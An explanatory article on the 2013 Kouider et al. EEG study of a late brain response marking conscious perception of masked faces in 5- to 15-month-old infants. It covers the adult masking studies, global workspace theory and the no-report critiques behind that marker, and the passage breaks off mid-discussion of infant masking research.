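# The 2013 study of a neural marker of consciousness in infants (Kouider et al.)

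## Conscious access and how it is detected in adults

In April 2013 Sid Kouider and eight colleagues published a study in *Science* on whether infants consciously perceive what they see. They recorded electrical brain activity in infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months while faces appeared briefly on a screen, with other pictures that made the faces hard to see. They found a late brain response that rose sharply near the display duration at which infants begin to look at the faces. Adults have a faster response that rises in much the same way and tracks whether they report having seen a picture.

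Infants cannot report what they see, so researchers first ask adults what they saw and identify the brain response that accompanies their reports. They then look for its counterpart in infants. The value of the infant result depends on how well the adult studies identified that response and on what kind of consciousness it indicates.

### Why infant behaviour does not settle the question

Adults process a good deal that they cannot report, so an infant who turns toward a face has processed it but may not be conscious of it. If an experimenter flashes a word or digit and hides it with a picture a few hundredths of a second later, people often deny having seen it, yet it can speed up their response to a related item that follows. Psychologists call this effect unconscious priming. Kouider and Dehaene (2007), in *Levels of processing during non-conscious perception*, reviewed the research and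 judged it well established that stimuli people cannot report activate a wide variety of processes. According to *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, people can process the meaning of such a stimulus and even prepare a movement in response to it.

Blindsight, a more dramatic case, can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, through which most visual information reaches the rest of the cortex. Patients report seeing nothing in part of the visual field. Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022) describe in *The nature of blindsight* how one patient, known as DB, could still guess correctly about stimuli there when experimenters made him choose between alternatives. *A little history goes a long way* recounts how the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz added "commentary keys", which patients pressed after each guess to indicate whether they had seen the stimulus. This let Weiskrantz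 measure what patients were aware of separately from what they could discriminate.

Two findings in the review by Derrien and colleagues bear directly on infants. Some patients move their eyes toward stimuli in the blind part of their visual field, so looking at something does not guarantee awareness of it. Another patient, GY, could respond correctly to a stimulus he did not report seeing, but fell to chance when he had to give the opposite response, such as "right" to an arrow pointing left. He could use the information for a simple reaction but not more flexibly.

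Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that these patients do have conscious vision, but in a poor form that they are reluctant to call seeing. There is a similar dispute about masked stimuli. Prieto, Montoro and colleagues (2025) note in *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing* that some researchers attribute most of the apparent unconscious processing to flawed methods. Researchers can question adults further, with finer rating scales or different instructions, but they can't do this with infants, so an infant's gaze is compatible with either conscious or unconscious processing.

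### Access and experience

The infant study concerns "consciousness" in only one of its meanings, conscious access. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, separated phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to perceive or feel something. A person has access consciousness of information when it is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Neuroscientists usually speak of conscious access, the state in which perceived information is available for report, memory and the control of action.

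Block used two examples to illustrate how experience and access might occur without each other. In the first, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. On Block's reading, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. In the second, an imagined "superblindsight" patient has no visual experience of an X in the blind field, but the knowledge that it is there pops into mind without prompting. No such patient is known, and Block claimed only that the case is conceivable.

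Block said that report is often the best practical guide to access, but he did not require it, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, likewise hold that conscious access can occur with or without overt report. An infant without language could therefore have conscious access, and the difficulty is in detecting it.

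Kouider and colleagues tested for conscious access. Whether a positive result also shows that infants have experiences depends on how access and experience are related. Mashour and colleagues cite the proposal that the global availability of information is what people experience as a conscious state, in which case evidence of access is evidence of experience. Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme disagree. Dehaene (2026) acknowledges their suggestion, in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, that a person may experience a strong stimulus they do not attend to, even though they cannot report it. If they are right, an infant who showed no sign of access might still have experiences.

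Many specialists believe that infants have experiences, regardless of the evidence on conscious access. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) surveyed people at two conferences, defining "consciousness" as phenomenal consciousness. Of the 247 who replied, 75% thought that newborns are typically conscious. When asked to choose the best guide to infant consciousness, with more than one answer allowed, 59% chose neural markers, about as many as chose behavioural ones.

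### Masking and event-related potentials

To find a neural marker of conscious access, researchers need stimuli that a person sometimes sees and sometimes misses, while as little else as possible changes. They can produce these by masking, in which a target picture appears for a few hundredths of a second and another picture, the mask, appears just before or after it at the same place or close by. When a mask follows very quickly, people do not see the target. As the delay grows, they begin to see it over a narrow range of delays. The delay at which the target becomes visible is its visibility threshold. Experimenters can also hold the masks constant and show the target for longer, as Kouider and colleagues did with infants, and the threshold is then a display duration.

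According to *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, recordings from single neurons in monkeys indicate that a mask leaves the first sweep of activity through the visual system largely intact, but weakens or cuts short the activity that would normally follow.

Electroencephalography (EEG) is fast enough to follow these events. Electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltages that large groups of neurons produce when they are active together. Other brain activity obscures the response to a single picture, so researchers present the picture many times and average the recordings, aligned to the moment it appeared. Unrelated activity tends to cancel out, leaving the event-related potential (ERP), a series of positive and negative waves. Each wave has a typical latency, the time between the appearance of the stimulus and the wave. Latency is different from display duration, so a digit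 shown for only 16 ms can evoke a wave 300 ms after it appears. EEG gives the timing of these waves to within a few milliseconds, but only a rough idea of where in the brain they come from.

### Global workspace theory and ignition

Some waves will differ between seen and unseen pictures only because the mask interfered less with the seen ones. A theory of conscious access helps to specify which differences matter. The infant study is based on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and which Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others later turned into a model of the brain. In the survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 39% of respondents found the theory promising, more than for any other theory offered.

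In this model, many specialised systems work unconsciously and in parallel, processing information such as faces or the positions of objects. A network of neurons with long-distance connections, spread over prefrontal, parietal and other areas of the cortex, can take up a piece of information from one of these systems and broadcast it to the rest. The information is then available for speech, memory and decision-making at the same time, and this availability is conscious access.

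Broadcasting begins with ignition, the sudden and self-sustaining spread of activity across distant brain areas. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, used a computer simulation of connected cortical areas to show how ignition could arise. A stimulus sends a wave of activity up from lower areas to higher ones. If the stimulus is very short, the wave is equally short and dies away. If the stimulus lasts beyond a critical duration, the higher areas become active enough to send signals back down, which strengthen the activity that excited them. This loop then sustains itself for 200 to 300 ms, even if the stimulus was brief.

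This gives a prediction that EEG can test. Early activity should increase steadily with the strength or duration of the stimulus. Late activity should be nonlinear, close to absent below a threshold and jumping to a high level above it. Proponents still defend both parts of this prediction, and Dehaene repeated them in his 2026 lectures. Other predictions of the theory have done less well in tests. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested 256 people under criteria that supporters of both theories had accepted beforehand. The prefrontal cortex did not show the ignition expected when a stimulus disappeared, although, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out, it responded strongly when the stimulus appeared.

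### The 2007 masking experiment

Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene tested the prediction on twelve adults in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (2007). On each trial, a digit (1, 4, 6 or 9) appeared for 16 ms at one of four positions near the centre of the screen. A mask of four letters then surrounded that position for 250 ms, starting 16, 33, 50, 66, 83 or 100 ms after the digit first appeared. On some additional trials, the mask appeared without a digit.

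On every trial, participants first decided whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, guessing if necessary. They then rated how visible it had been by moving a cursor along a scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility". Like the commentary keys in blindsight research, this gave separate measures of what people could discriminate and what they said they saw.

The ratings fell into two clusters, one at zero and one near the top of the scale, so the researchers could divide the trials into "seen" and "not seen". The share of seen trials followed an S-shaped curve, changing little between delays of 16 and 33 ms, rising steeply from 33 to 66 ms and then flattening. The subjective threshold, taken as the steepest point of each person's curve, averaged 43.9 ms. Accuracy in comparing the digit with 5 followed a similar curve, with a threshold of 40.8 ms, and people with a high threshold on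 one measure tended to have a high threshold on the other. The researchers excluded from this comparison one person whose threshold was 52 ms by report but only 15 ms by accuracy. At delays of 50 and 66 ms, participants did better than chance at comparing the digit with 5 even when they reported not seeing it.

The brain recordings posed a technical problem, because the mask evokes waves of its own and these overlap with the response to the digit. Del Cul and colleagues lined up the recordings on the onset of the mask, subtracted the response to the mask alone, and lined up the remainder on the onset of the digit. Five waves evoked by the digit emerged. The last of them was the P3b, a positive wave that begins about 300 ms after a stimulus in adults. (Del Cul and colleagues call it the P3, and Kouider and colleagues the P300.)

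They then applied two independent criteria for a correlate of conscious access. One was the nonlinear profile: the size of the wave should follow the same S-shaped curve across delays as the reports of seeing. Writing A(d) for the size of a wave at a delay of d milliseconds, the test was whether

A(66) − A(33) > [A(33) − A(16)] + [A(83) − A(66)].

Both sides of the comparison cover about 33 ms of added delay, so a wave that grows linearly with delay gives the same value on each side. Only a wave that grows fastest around the threshold passes the test.

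The other criterion was the difference between seen and not-seen trials at a fixed delay of 50 ms. The digit, the mask and the timing were the same on every trial and only the participant's report varied, so a difference between the two sets of trials could not come from the display. Three participants had too few trials of one kind, which left nine for this comparison.

| Wave | Approximate onset after the digit | Change as the delay lengthens | Seen versus not seen at 50 ms |
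|---|---|---|---|
| P1a | 85 ms | No significant change | No significant difference |
| P1b | 115 ms | Grows, without the S-shape | No significant difference |
| N1 | 150 ms | No significant change | No significant difference |
| N2 | 180 ms | Grows, without the S-shape | No significant difference |
| P3b | 270–300 ms | Jumps around the threshold | Larger on seen trials |

The P3b met both criteria, and no other component met either. The digit itself never changed, so the stability of the P1a and N1 does not contradict the prediction that early activity grows with the stimulus. Longer delays only allowed more time for processing the digit before the mask intervened. The N2, for example, started at a fixed interval after the digit and stopped at a fixed interval after the mask, so it lasted longer when the delay was longer.

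Del Cul and colleagues also estimated where the activity came from. Before about 300 ms, it moved forward from the back of the brain and grew gradually with the delay. It then surged in the lower part of the prefrontal cortex and simultaneously returned in the visual areas that had responded earlier. This pattern fits ignition better than Lamme's proposal that awareness arises from earlier and more local feedback among visual areas. The estimated locations are weaker evidence than the timing, because many arrangements of sources can produce the same voltages on the scalp.

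Digits that participants reported not seeing still evoked a small late positive wave, which faded quickly but was larger than the response to the mask alone. Late activity therefore doesn't prove conscious access by itself, and the P3b is useful as a marker because it increases sharply when digits are seen.

The experiment was small, and Del Cul and colleagues acknowledged its limits. They had made many statistical comparisons and their key effects were only weakly significant, although they thought a false positive unlikely because two separate analyses agreed. A more sensitive method might find earlier signs of awareness. The P3b might also be unnecessary for conscious perception when participants do not have to report anything, which later became the main objection to using it as a marker of consciousness. A correlation with reports also does not show that the late activity causes awareness.

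The two criteria differ in how well they transfer to infants. Comparing seen with not-seen trials at a fixed delay requires a report on every trial, which no infant can give. The nonlinear profile requires only an estimate of the visibility threshold, which researchers can get from infants' looking behaviour. But when a face becomes visible because it stays on the screen longer, the stimulus changes along with its visibility. Without a comparison that holds the stimulus constant, the argument for conscious access in infants has to depend on the shape of the late response.

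## The infant experiment and its results

Kouider and colleagues took their estimates of infants' visibility thresholds from a study of looking behaviour that two of them had published in 2010. Such estimates have to be independent of the brain recordings, because researchers who searched the recordings for the display duration with the steepest change would find one even in random noise.

### The looking study behind the thresholds

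Gelskov and Kouider (2010), in *Psychophysical thresholds of face visibility during infancy*, looked for the shortest display duration at which a masked face attracts an infant's gaze. They used preferential looking, a method that relies on infants' tendency to turn toward faces. If infants look toward the face more often than chance, some of them must have detected it. The faces appeared for 300 ms or less.

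Infants of 5 and 10 months looked at the faces only when they were shown for at least 150 ms, about three times the adult threshold. At 15 months the threshold was between 50 and 100 ms, close to that of adults. Gelskov and Kouider concluded that face visibility hardly changes between 5 and 10 months and then improves radically. The 15-month-olds also used memory to perform better, so their looking may not have depended only on how well they saw each face.

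A looking threshold is an imperfect estimate of a visibility threshold. An infant may see a face without turning toward it, which would make the estimate too high. As the blindsight patients show, a person's eyes may also move toward something the person does not report seeing, which would make the estimate too low.

The estimate is least certain at 12 months, an age that Gelskov and Kouider did not test and that falls within the period of rapid improvement. Kouider, Long and colleagues (2015), in *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants*, assumed a threshold of about 100 ms at this age. But in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (Goupil and Kouider, 2016), 55 infants of this age looked toward masked faces more often than chance only when the faces were shown for 200 to 300 ms, and not for 50 to 150 ms. The two looking tasks may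 have differed in difficulty. Still, if the later figure is more accurate, a jump in the brain response at about 100 ms would occur at durations too short to attract a 12-month-old's gaze.

### Recording from infants

The 2013 results come from 80 infants: 30 aged 5 months, 29 aged 12 months and 21 aged 15 months. Each wore a cap with 128 electrodes. The journalist Paul Gabrielsen reported that more than 240 infants took part, but that the researchers could not use the data from about two thirds of them because they moved, which produces far larger voltages than the brain does. Some infants pulled off the electrodes, according to DTU Compute (2013), the department of the Technical University of Denmark where one of the researchers worked. The remaining infants could sit still and watch, so they may not represent all infants of their age. This selection would not by itself create a jump at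 a particular display duration, but it left few infants in each age group.

The infants sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen. In Scientific American's *What Do Babies Really Know?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch writes that the parents wore blindfolds so that they could not influence their children's responses. The infants watched streams of pictures, some containing a photograph of a smiling young woman and others only meaningless patterns. According to Science News' *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies’ brains*, a bell sounded with each picture, and the bells formed a simple melody to hold the infants' attention.

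The face appeared for 17 to 300 ms. For each age, this range included durations below and above the threshold the researchers expected from the looking study. The pictures before and after the face in the stream served as masks.

To remove the brain's responses to the masks and bells, the researchers subtracted the response to a stream with only patterns from the response to a stream with a face, much as Del Cul and colleagues had done with adults. The method works fully only if the responses to face and mask simply add together. In a later experiment by Kouider, Long and colleagues, one of the usual face responses was unusually small, and they suspected that the responses to face and mask had not quite added together.

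The response that remains after the subtraction does not necessarily show that infants recognized the image as a face. *Rapid categorization of natural face images in the infant right hemisphere* points out that the patterns in the 2013 study differed from the faces in basic visual features. Contrast or the arrangement of edges could therefore explain part of the difference between the two responses. This problem affects claims about face recognition more than claims about a threshold, since a jump at a particular duration still needs an explanation whichever features of the face produced it.

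### From early waves to the late slow wave

Infants' responses to briefly presented pictures unfold over more than a second. In the 2013 study, Kouider, Long and colleagues showed masked pictures to 28 infants aged 12 months and recorded four important waves in these responses, using electrodes chosen for their sensitivity to faces.

The first is the P1, an early positive wave over the visual areas at the back of the head. A negative wave, the N290, follows at about 250 to 350 ms, and then a positive wave, the P400, at about 300 to 600 ms. According to *Maturational trajectory of fusiform gyrus neural activity when viewing faces*, the N290 is often different for faces than for objects or patterns. Researchers regard it as a probable precursor of the N170, which adults produce about 170 ms after seeing a face. By 12 months, turning a face upside down affects the N290 the same way it affects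 the adult N170.

The last of the four is the late slow wave, which Kouider and colleagues proposed as the infant counterpart of the P3b. In the 2015 recordings, it began at about 700 ms and peaked at about 1,000 ms. It was negative over the back and sides of the head, whereas the P3b is positive. Koch describes a sustained positive voltage over the front of the head in the 2013 recordings, mainly in infants of 12 months or older. The sign of a scalp voltage depends on the position of the electrodes and the orientation of the underlying neurons, so a difference in sign does not rule out a common function. But the researchers could not match the two waves by appearance alone, so they based the comparison on how the waves change with visibility.

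Earlier research had linked the late slow wave to recognition memory, attention and the detection of novelty, and the 2013 study found that it was stronger for faces than for patterns in the older infants. Kouider, Long and colleagues compared faces with flowers, which are also meaningful pictures. The P1 did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.78), but the P400 (p = 0.023) and the late slow wave (p = 0.040) were larger for faces. This is only modest evidence that the later waves are more sensitive to what a picture shows, because the overall test for a difference in this sensitivity among the waves was not significant (p = 0.135).

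### Telling a jump from steady growth

The main analysis of the 2013 study tested how the response changed with display duration. A linear contrast tests whether the voltage grows steadily as the face stays on the screen longer, while a nonlinear contrast, like the test in the adult study, tests whether the voltage changes fastest at the expected threshold.

The gaps between durations can be unequal, so the relevant quantity is the slope, or the change in voltage for each added millisecond. If A(d) is the voltage when the face lasts d milliseconds, the slope between a shorter duration d₁ and a longer one d₂ is

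[A(d₂) − A(d₁)] / (d₂ − d₁).

The following voltages are invented to show how this works for an infant whose expected threshold lies between 50 and 100 ms. They are negative because the late slow wave is negative at the back of the head.

| Display duration | Invented voltage | Change from the previous duration | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 0 µV | – | – |
| 50 ms | 0 µV | 0 µV over 33 ms | 0 µV per ms |
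| 100 ms | −4 µV | −4 µV over 50 ms | −0.08 µV per ms |
| 250 ms | −4.75 µV | −0.75 µV over 150 ms | −0.005 µV per ms |

The voltage does not change below 50 ms, and it changes 16 times as fast between 50 and 100 ms as between 100 and 250 ms. This steep middle slope is expected if the response jumps at the threshold.

If the voltage fell along a straight line by 0.02 µV for every added millisecond, it would drop by 0.66 µV over the first gap, 1 µV over the second and 3 µV over the third. The last drop would be the largest only because the last gap is the longest. The slope would be −0.02 µV per ms over all three gaps, so the nonlinear contrast would show no effect.

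The linear contrast alone cannot distinguish these two cases. The voltage in the first example is also stronger at long durations than at short ones, so a test for steady growth would detect part of the jump. The evidence for a threshold has to come from the nonlinear contrast.

A handful of display durations can locate a jump only roughly. The invented voltages would look the same whether the response appeared suddenly at 75 ms or built up smoothly from 50 to 100 ms. Averaging adds to the uncertainty because the group average would rise gradually even if every infant had an abrupt threshold, each at a slightly different duration. A group average that rises steeply in the middle is consistent with the all-or-none ignition that global workspace theory predicts, but it does not show that ignition occurs on single trials.

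### Results in the older infants

In the 12- and 15-month-olds, the linear effect began about 180 ms after the face appeared. From then on, the longer the face had been shown, the larger the response. The nonlinear effect began at around 750 ms, when the late slow wave jumped at the expected threshold and then remained strong.

Global workspace theory predicts this order, and Del Cul and colleagues had found it in adults. The early result does not prove that the first responses are strictly linear, because a small departure from a straight line could escape detection in groups of this size. The timing is harder to dismiss, because if the late jump merely passed on a jump in the early visual response, the nonlinear effect should have appeared in the early waves too.

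### Results at 5 months

The youngest infants, the 5-month-olds, also showed a nonlinear late response, but a much weaker one. A trend began about 900 ms after the face appeared and became statistically significant only at 1,320 ms. When the researchers compared faces with patterns across all display durations, they found no overall difference in this group's late slow wave.

Duration can have a nonlinear effect on the late response even when faces and patterns show no overall difference. If only the longer-lasting faces evoke a late response, averaging them with the shorter ones can hide a weak response. But without an overall difference, the 5-month result depends on the shape of a small and noisy signal. In the older infants, the researchers could first establish that the late slow wave distinguished faces from patterns and then examine how it changed with duration.

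The youngest group also lacked a clear face effect in the N290, although other researchers have found one at this age. In *Charting development of ERP components on face-categorization*, 80 infants saw faces and other pictures at 5 months and again at 10 months. At both ages, the P1, the N290 and a later negative wave differed between faces and other pictures. The P400 also differed, but that effect disappeared under a second way of measuring it. The brains of 5-month-olds can evidently distinguish faces from other things within about 300 ms. The brief display, the masking and the sample of only 30 infants may have made the distinction harder to detect in the 2013 study.

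Several press reports mentioned that the late response was weaker at 5 months, but the two official announcements did not. Inserm's *Are babies endowed with consciousness?* (2013), a press release from the French medical research institute, reported the same late nonlinear response in all age groups. DTU Compute announced that children from the age of five months have the same consciousness as adults. Koch, however, called the evidence in the youngest infants less compelling.

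Kouider himself accepted a more limited reading. A neuroscientist writing in The Conversation reported his comment that the 5-month result is consistent with a reduced or different form of conscious experience. He speculated that it might be "pre-consciousness", in which an infant experiences basic features such as colour and brightness without the rich meaning they have for adults. The EEG results do not test this idea, because a weak late response does not show which features an infant experiences.

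### Display duration and latency

Several press accounts confused how long a face must stay on the screen with how long the brain takes to respond to it. Science News reported that 12- and 15-month-olds needed to see each image for about three quarters of a second, and 5-month-olds for almost a second. Those figures are the latencies of the late brain response, and no face was shown for longer than 300 ms.

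The Los Angeles Times' *Adult consciousness may be present in infants’ minds, study says* made the same mistake about adults, reporting that they consciously perceive an image when it flashes for at least 300 ms. Another article in Scientific American repeated it. But 300 ms is the latency of the P3b, and adults in the 2007 experiment often saw digits that lasted only 16 ms. DTU Compute's account and Live Science's *Babies Have Consciousness, Study Finds* both distinguished the latency of the P3b from the duration of the image.

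| Age | Display duration at which a masked face becomes visible or attracts the gaze | Latency of the nonlinear late response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | About 150 ms | Trend from about 900 ms, significant from 1,320 ms |
| 12 months | Uncertain: about 100 ms assumed, 200 ms in a later test | About 750 ms |
| 15 months | 50 to 100 ms | About 750 ms |
| Adults | About 50 ms | About 300 ms |

By 15 months, infants need to see a face for barely longer than adults do, but their late response still takes more than twice as long to begin. Under the authors' interpretation, a 15-month-old can become conscious of a face more than half a second after it disappears.

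### Why the response is slow

Kouider told Live Science that the process is about four times slower in the youngest infants than in adults (1.3 seconds compared with 0.3 seconds). But 1,320 ms is when the effect became statistically significant, and a weak response takes longer to stand out from noise even if it starts at the same time as a strong one. Measured from the start of the trend at 900 ms, the response is about three times slower than in adults. In the older infants it is about two and a half times slower.

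Kouider attributed the delay to two features of the immature brain. Infants have little myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres that speeds up signals. The prefrontal cortex also develops more slowly than other areas and changes considerably at around one year of age. Since ignition depends on signals passing back and forth between distant areas, slow connections would delay it at every pass.

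If this explanation is right, infants' late responses should lag further behind those of adults than their early ones do, and the ERPs are consistent with this. The N290 comes less than twice as late as the N170, its probable adult counterpart, while the late slow wave comes at least two and a half times as late as the P3b. Goupil and Kouider found a similar delay in another response from the front of the brain, which came about 400 ms after 12-month-olds made an error, compared with about 100 ms in adults. They too suggested weak myelination as the cause. However, neither experiment measured myelin, and the comparison of late waves assumes that the late slow wave and the P3b reflect the same process.

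## Does the late response show conscious perception?

Kouider and colleagues recorded voltages. To get from voltages to consciousness, they needed an argument with three premises:

1. In adults, a late response that jumps at the visibility threshold marks conscious perception.
2. The late slow wave is the infant counterpart of that response.
3. The late slow wave jumps at the display duration at which faces become visible to infants.

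The conclusion is that infants consciously perceive faces that stay on the screen for longer than this. "Conscious perception" here means conscious access. If one of the premises is false, this experiment would not be good evidence that infants are conscious, though they may still be.

### The adult response without a reporting task

The experiments that linked the P3b to consciousness required adults to report what they saw. People who see a digit and have to rate it also hold it in memory, categorise it and judge how sure they are. They do much less of this with a digit they have missed, so the P3b could reflect this extra processing rather than conscious perception. Researchers try to separate the two with no-report experiments, in which people are shown stimuli that they do not have to judge or report.

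Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, using faces and masks adapted from the infant study. They followed its method of testing whether a response grows steadily or jumps. A face appeared for 8 ms, and the first of two masks followed 17, 33, 50, 67 or 83 ms after the face's onset. The researchers adjusted the contrast of the faces so that each person would see about half of them at the middle delay.

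The 25 adults in the final sample did two tasks. In the report condition, they pressed a button after each trial to say whether they had seen a face. They reported seeing 1% and 4% of the faces at the two shortest delays, 58% at the middle one, and 89% and 95% at the two longest. In the no-report condition, they watched for a green ring that sometimes appeared where the faces did, so they were attending where and when the faces appeared but had no task involving them.

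The researchers decided in advance what would count as a jump. A wave had to increase significantly from 33 to 50 ms and again from 50 to 67 ms, with little or no change between the two shortest delays or between the two longest.

| Wave | Time after the face | With reporting | Without reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100–140 ms | Grows without a jump | Grows without a jump |
| N170 | 140–200 ms | Grows, then shrinks at the longest delay | Grows up to the middle delay, then levels off |
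| N2 | 250–290 ms | No jump | Jumps at the threshold |
| P3b | 300–500 ms | Rises sharply from the middle delay and keeps growing | Absent |

Without the reporting task, the P3b did not rise significantly above zero even at delays where people had reported seeing nearly every face. *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts* (Chen, Cheng and Hsieh, 2022) likewise found in modified no-report experiments that the P3b did not vary with how consciously people perceived a stimulus.

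The wave that did jump, the N2, was a negative voltage over the front and centre of the head. (Del Cul and colleagues used the same name for a wave that began at about 180 ms and did not jump.) The evidence for the N2 has its own weakness, because the wave jumped only in the condition in which participants gave no reports. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the larger P3b hid the jump in the report condition, but among the participants with the smallest P3b they found only hints of the expected pattern.

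One objection to no-report experiments is that people with no task involving the faces may still name them, remember them or wonder about them, a difficulty known as the "bored monkey problem". This is a reason to doubt that the N2 reflects perception alone, but it does not support the P3b as a marker of consciousness, because this thinking cannot explain why the P3b disappears. A defender of the P3b could instead suggest that people saw fewer faces when they had no reason to look for them. Cohen and colleagues designed the ring task to prevent this, but acknowledge that they cannot be certain it did.

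Another defence is that the P3b accompanies conscious experience only when a task requires people to use that experience. The infant argument could still hold if so. It depends on the late response being absent when there is no conscious perception, which can be true even if some conscious perceptions don't produce one. The no-report results show that people can probably see a face without a P3b, but not that a P3b can occur when people see nothing.

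*Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?* (Passos-Ferreira, 2024) cites a finding that P300 responses can occur in comatose patients, so the mere presence of a P300 is poor evidence of consciousness. A jump in the response at the visibility threshold is a stricter test, but it was developed with adults who were awake and reporting what they saw. In 2013 the cognitive neuroscientist Teodora Gliga told Science News that nobody had yet confirmed, in adults or children, that such a series of brain responses reflects a transition from unconscious to conscious perception.

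### Late activity that remains

Some late activity can persist without a task, at least in hearing. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (2021), Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues played faint vowels in continuous noise to 20 adults. In one session, participants identified each vowel and rated how well they had heard it. In another, they did unrelated tasks while the same sounds played. When asked at random moments what was on their mind, they chose the sound 19% of the time.

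The P300 again disappeared when people had no task involving the sounds, but other activity with a different distribution over the scalp continued until about 700 ms after the sound. The researchers could use the activity between 250 and 700 ms to predict, better than chance, whether a participant would say that the sound was on their mind. Seven other people who never did the reporting task showed the same activity, so it was not carried over from reporting.

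Sergent and colleagues concluded that conscious access has its own late activity, and that deciding what to report adds the P300. They could not exclude that this late activity was confined to the temporal lobes, which contain the auditory cortex. If it was, it would fall short of the widespread broadcasting that global workspace theory describes. Cohen and colleagues studied vision and found no comparable sustained activity without a task.

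### Averages and single trials

Sergent and colleagues also criticised the nonlinear test, citing the infant study as one that had relied on it. An average response can jump at the threshold because the response grows steeply on every trial. It may also jump because each trial ends in either a low or a high state, and more trials reach the high state as the stimulus gets stronger. Global workspace theory predicts the split into two states.

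The two cases differ in how much the response varies from trial to trial. Suppose that the low state has an average voltage L, the high state has an average voltage H, and a fraction p of trials reach the high state. If random noise adds the same variance σ² in both states, then

average = L + p(H − L)

variance = σ² + p(1 − p)(H − L)².

The last term is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. If H is 4 µV above L, for example, the split adds 4 µV² to the variance at the threshold and nothing well below or above it. The variance has no such peak if the response simply grows on every trial.

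In the vowel experiment, the average response grew nonlinearly before 200 ms, but variability peaked later, from about 250 ms. A nonlinear average can therefore occur before brain activity divides into two states. The infant results are averages, so they don't show whether the late slow wave divides in this way. But a general tendency toward nonlinear responses would not explain these results, since only the late response was detectably nonlinear in the older infants.

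The variability test also needs more support. Cohen and colleagues tried it on their own recordings and found only part of the expected peak when participants did not report what they saw, and no peak when they did.

### What the absence of a task means for infants

The infants only had to watch, so their late response cannot come from deciding what to report or preparing to press a button. The infant experiment therefore avoids the main objection to the adult experiments.

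The infants had no task, which makes the P3b a less obvious counterpart to their late slow wave. Adults who watched similar masked faces without reporting them had no P3b, so if the two responses are equivalent, we need to explain why infants produced theirs without a task. Perhaps the infants attended to each face and remembered it of their own accord. The adults were looking for green rings and could ignore the faces, whereas the infants had nothing else to look for and are strongly drawn to faces. If people spontaneously attend to and remember only things they consciously perceive, the late slow wave is still evidence of conscious access.

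The late slow wave might instead correspond to an adult response that does not depend on a task. Latency does not rule out the N2. Adults produce it at 250 to 290 ms, so it would have to be 2.6 to 3 times slower in infants to match the late slow wave at 750 ms, which is not much more than the 2.5 times required for the P3b. Duration is a better reason to doubt this match, because the N2 lasts only 50 to 100 ms and the late slow wave is sustained. The late activity in the vowel experiment is also sustained, but researchers have not yet shown an equivalent for masked faces.

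### Matching an infant wave to an adult one

Charles Nelson, a neuropsychologist at Harvard Medical School, objected to the comparison when the study appeared. He told Gabrielsen that ERPs "change dramatically over the first few years of life", and that he would be reluctant to attribute the same mental operation to infants and adults because their brain activity looked similar. Kouider agreed that the infant waves are not exactly the same as the adult ones, but replied that the response he had found had the same characteristics as the adult one.

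Like the adult marker of consciousness, the infants' response comes late, lasts, and jumps at the visibility threshold, whereas earlier activity grows steadily the longer a face is shown. Comparing infant and adult waves on these features is reasonable, but more than one process could produce a late jump. The late slow wave is linked to attention, memory and novelty, so the jump might only mean that infants attend to a face, or remember it, once it has been on the screen long enough to detect.

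Whether this is a rival explanation depends on how attention and memory are related to consciousness. Kouider told Gabrielsen that the wave suggests the infant briefly holds the image in working memory, and that consciousness is composed of working memory. On that view, a link with memory supports his interpretation. Others think some of these processes can be unconscious. In *Markers of consciousness in infants*, Frohlich and Bayne (2024) cite evidence from blindsight and normal vision that a stimulus may attract attention without being consciously perceived.

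The function of the P3b is just as disputed, and one leading proposal is that it reflects memory storage. If the infants' late response and the P3b both reflect memory, Kouider was right to match them, but neither is necessarily a marker of consciousness.

The infant "positive slow wave" is another candidate marker of conscious perception. *Development, Insults and Predisposing Factors of the Brain's Predictive Coding System* reports that researchers regard it as an early precursor of the P300. It occurs between 700 and 1,000 ms, about when Kouider and colleagues recorded the negative late slow wave in 2015. It increases in response to infrequent stimuli, and researchers have traditionally taken it as a sign that infants are updating their memory of something they have only partly encoded. The threshold test favors the late slow wave only if the positive slow wave would fail it.

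Frohlich and Bayne doubt that researchers can confidently apply any single adult marker to infants. They propose looking for several markers that emerge at a similar age, so that the case for consciousness does not depend on just one. The neuroscientist Lawrence Ward told Gabrielsen in 2013 that the infant study was well executed but not definitive, and that he expected several patterns of brain activity to turn out to correlate with consciousness.

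### Whether faces become visible at the jump

The thresholds came from a separate looking study, which had not tested 12-month-olds, so the evidence links the brain responses of one group of infants with the gaze of another. It does not show that individual infants whose late response jumped at a shorter duration also began to look at the faces at a shorter duration.

It is also unclear whether masks affect 5-month-olds as they affect adults. Nakashima, Kanazawa and Yamaguchi (2021), in *Perception of invisible masked objects in early infancy*, tested infants of 3 to 8 months using a mask of four dots around a face. Adults see the face if the dots disappear with it, but often miss it if the dots stay on the screen a little longer.

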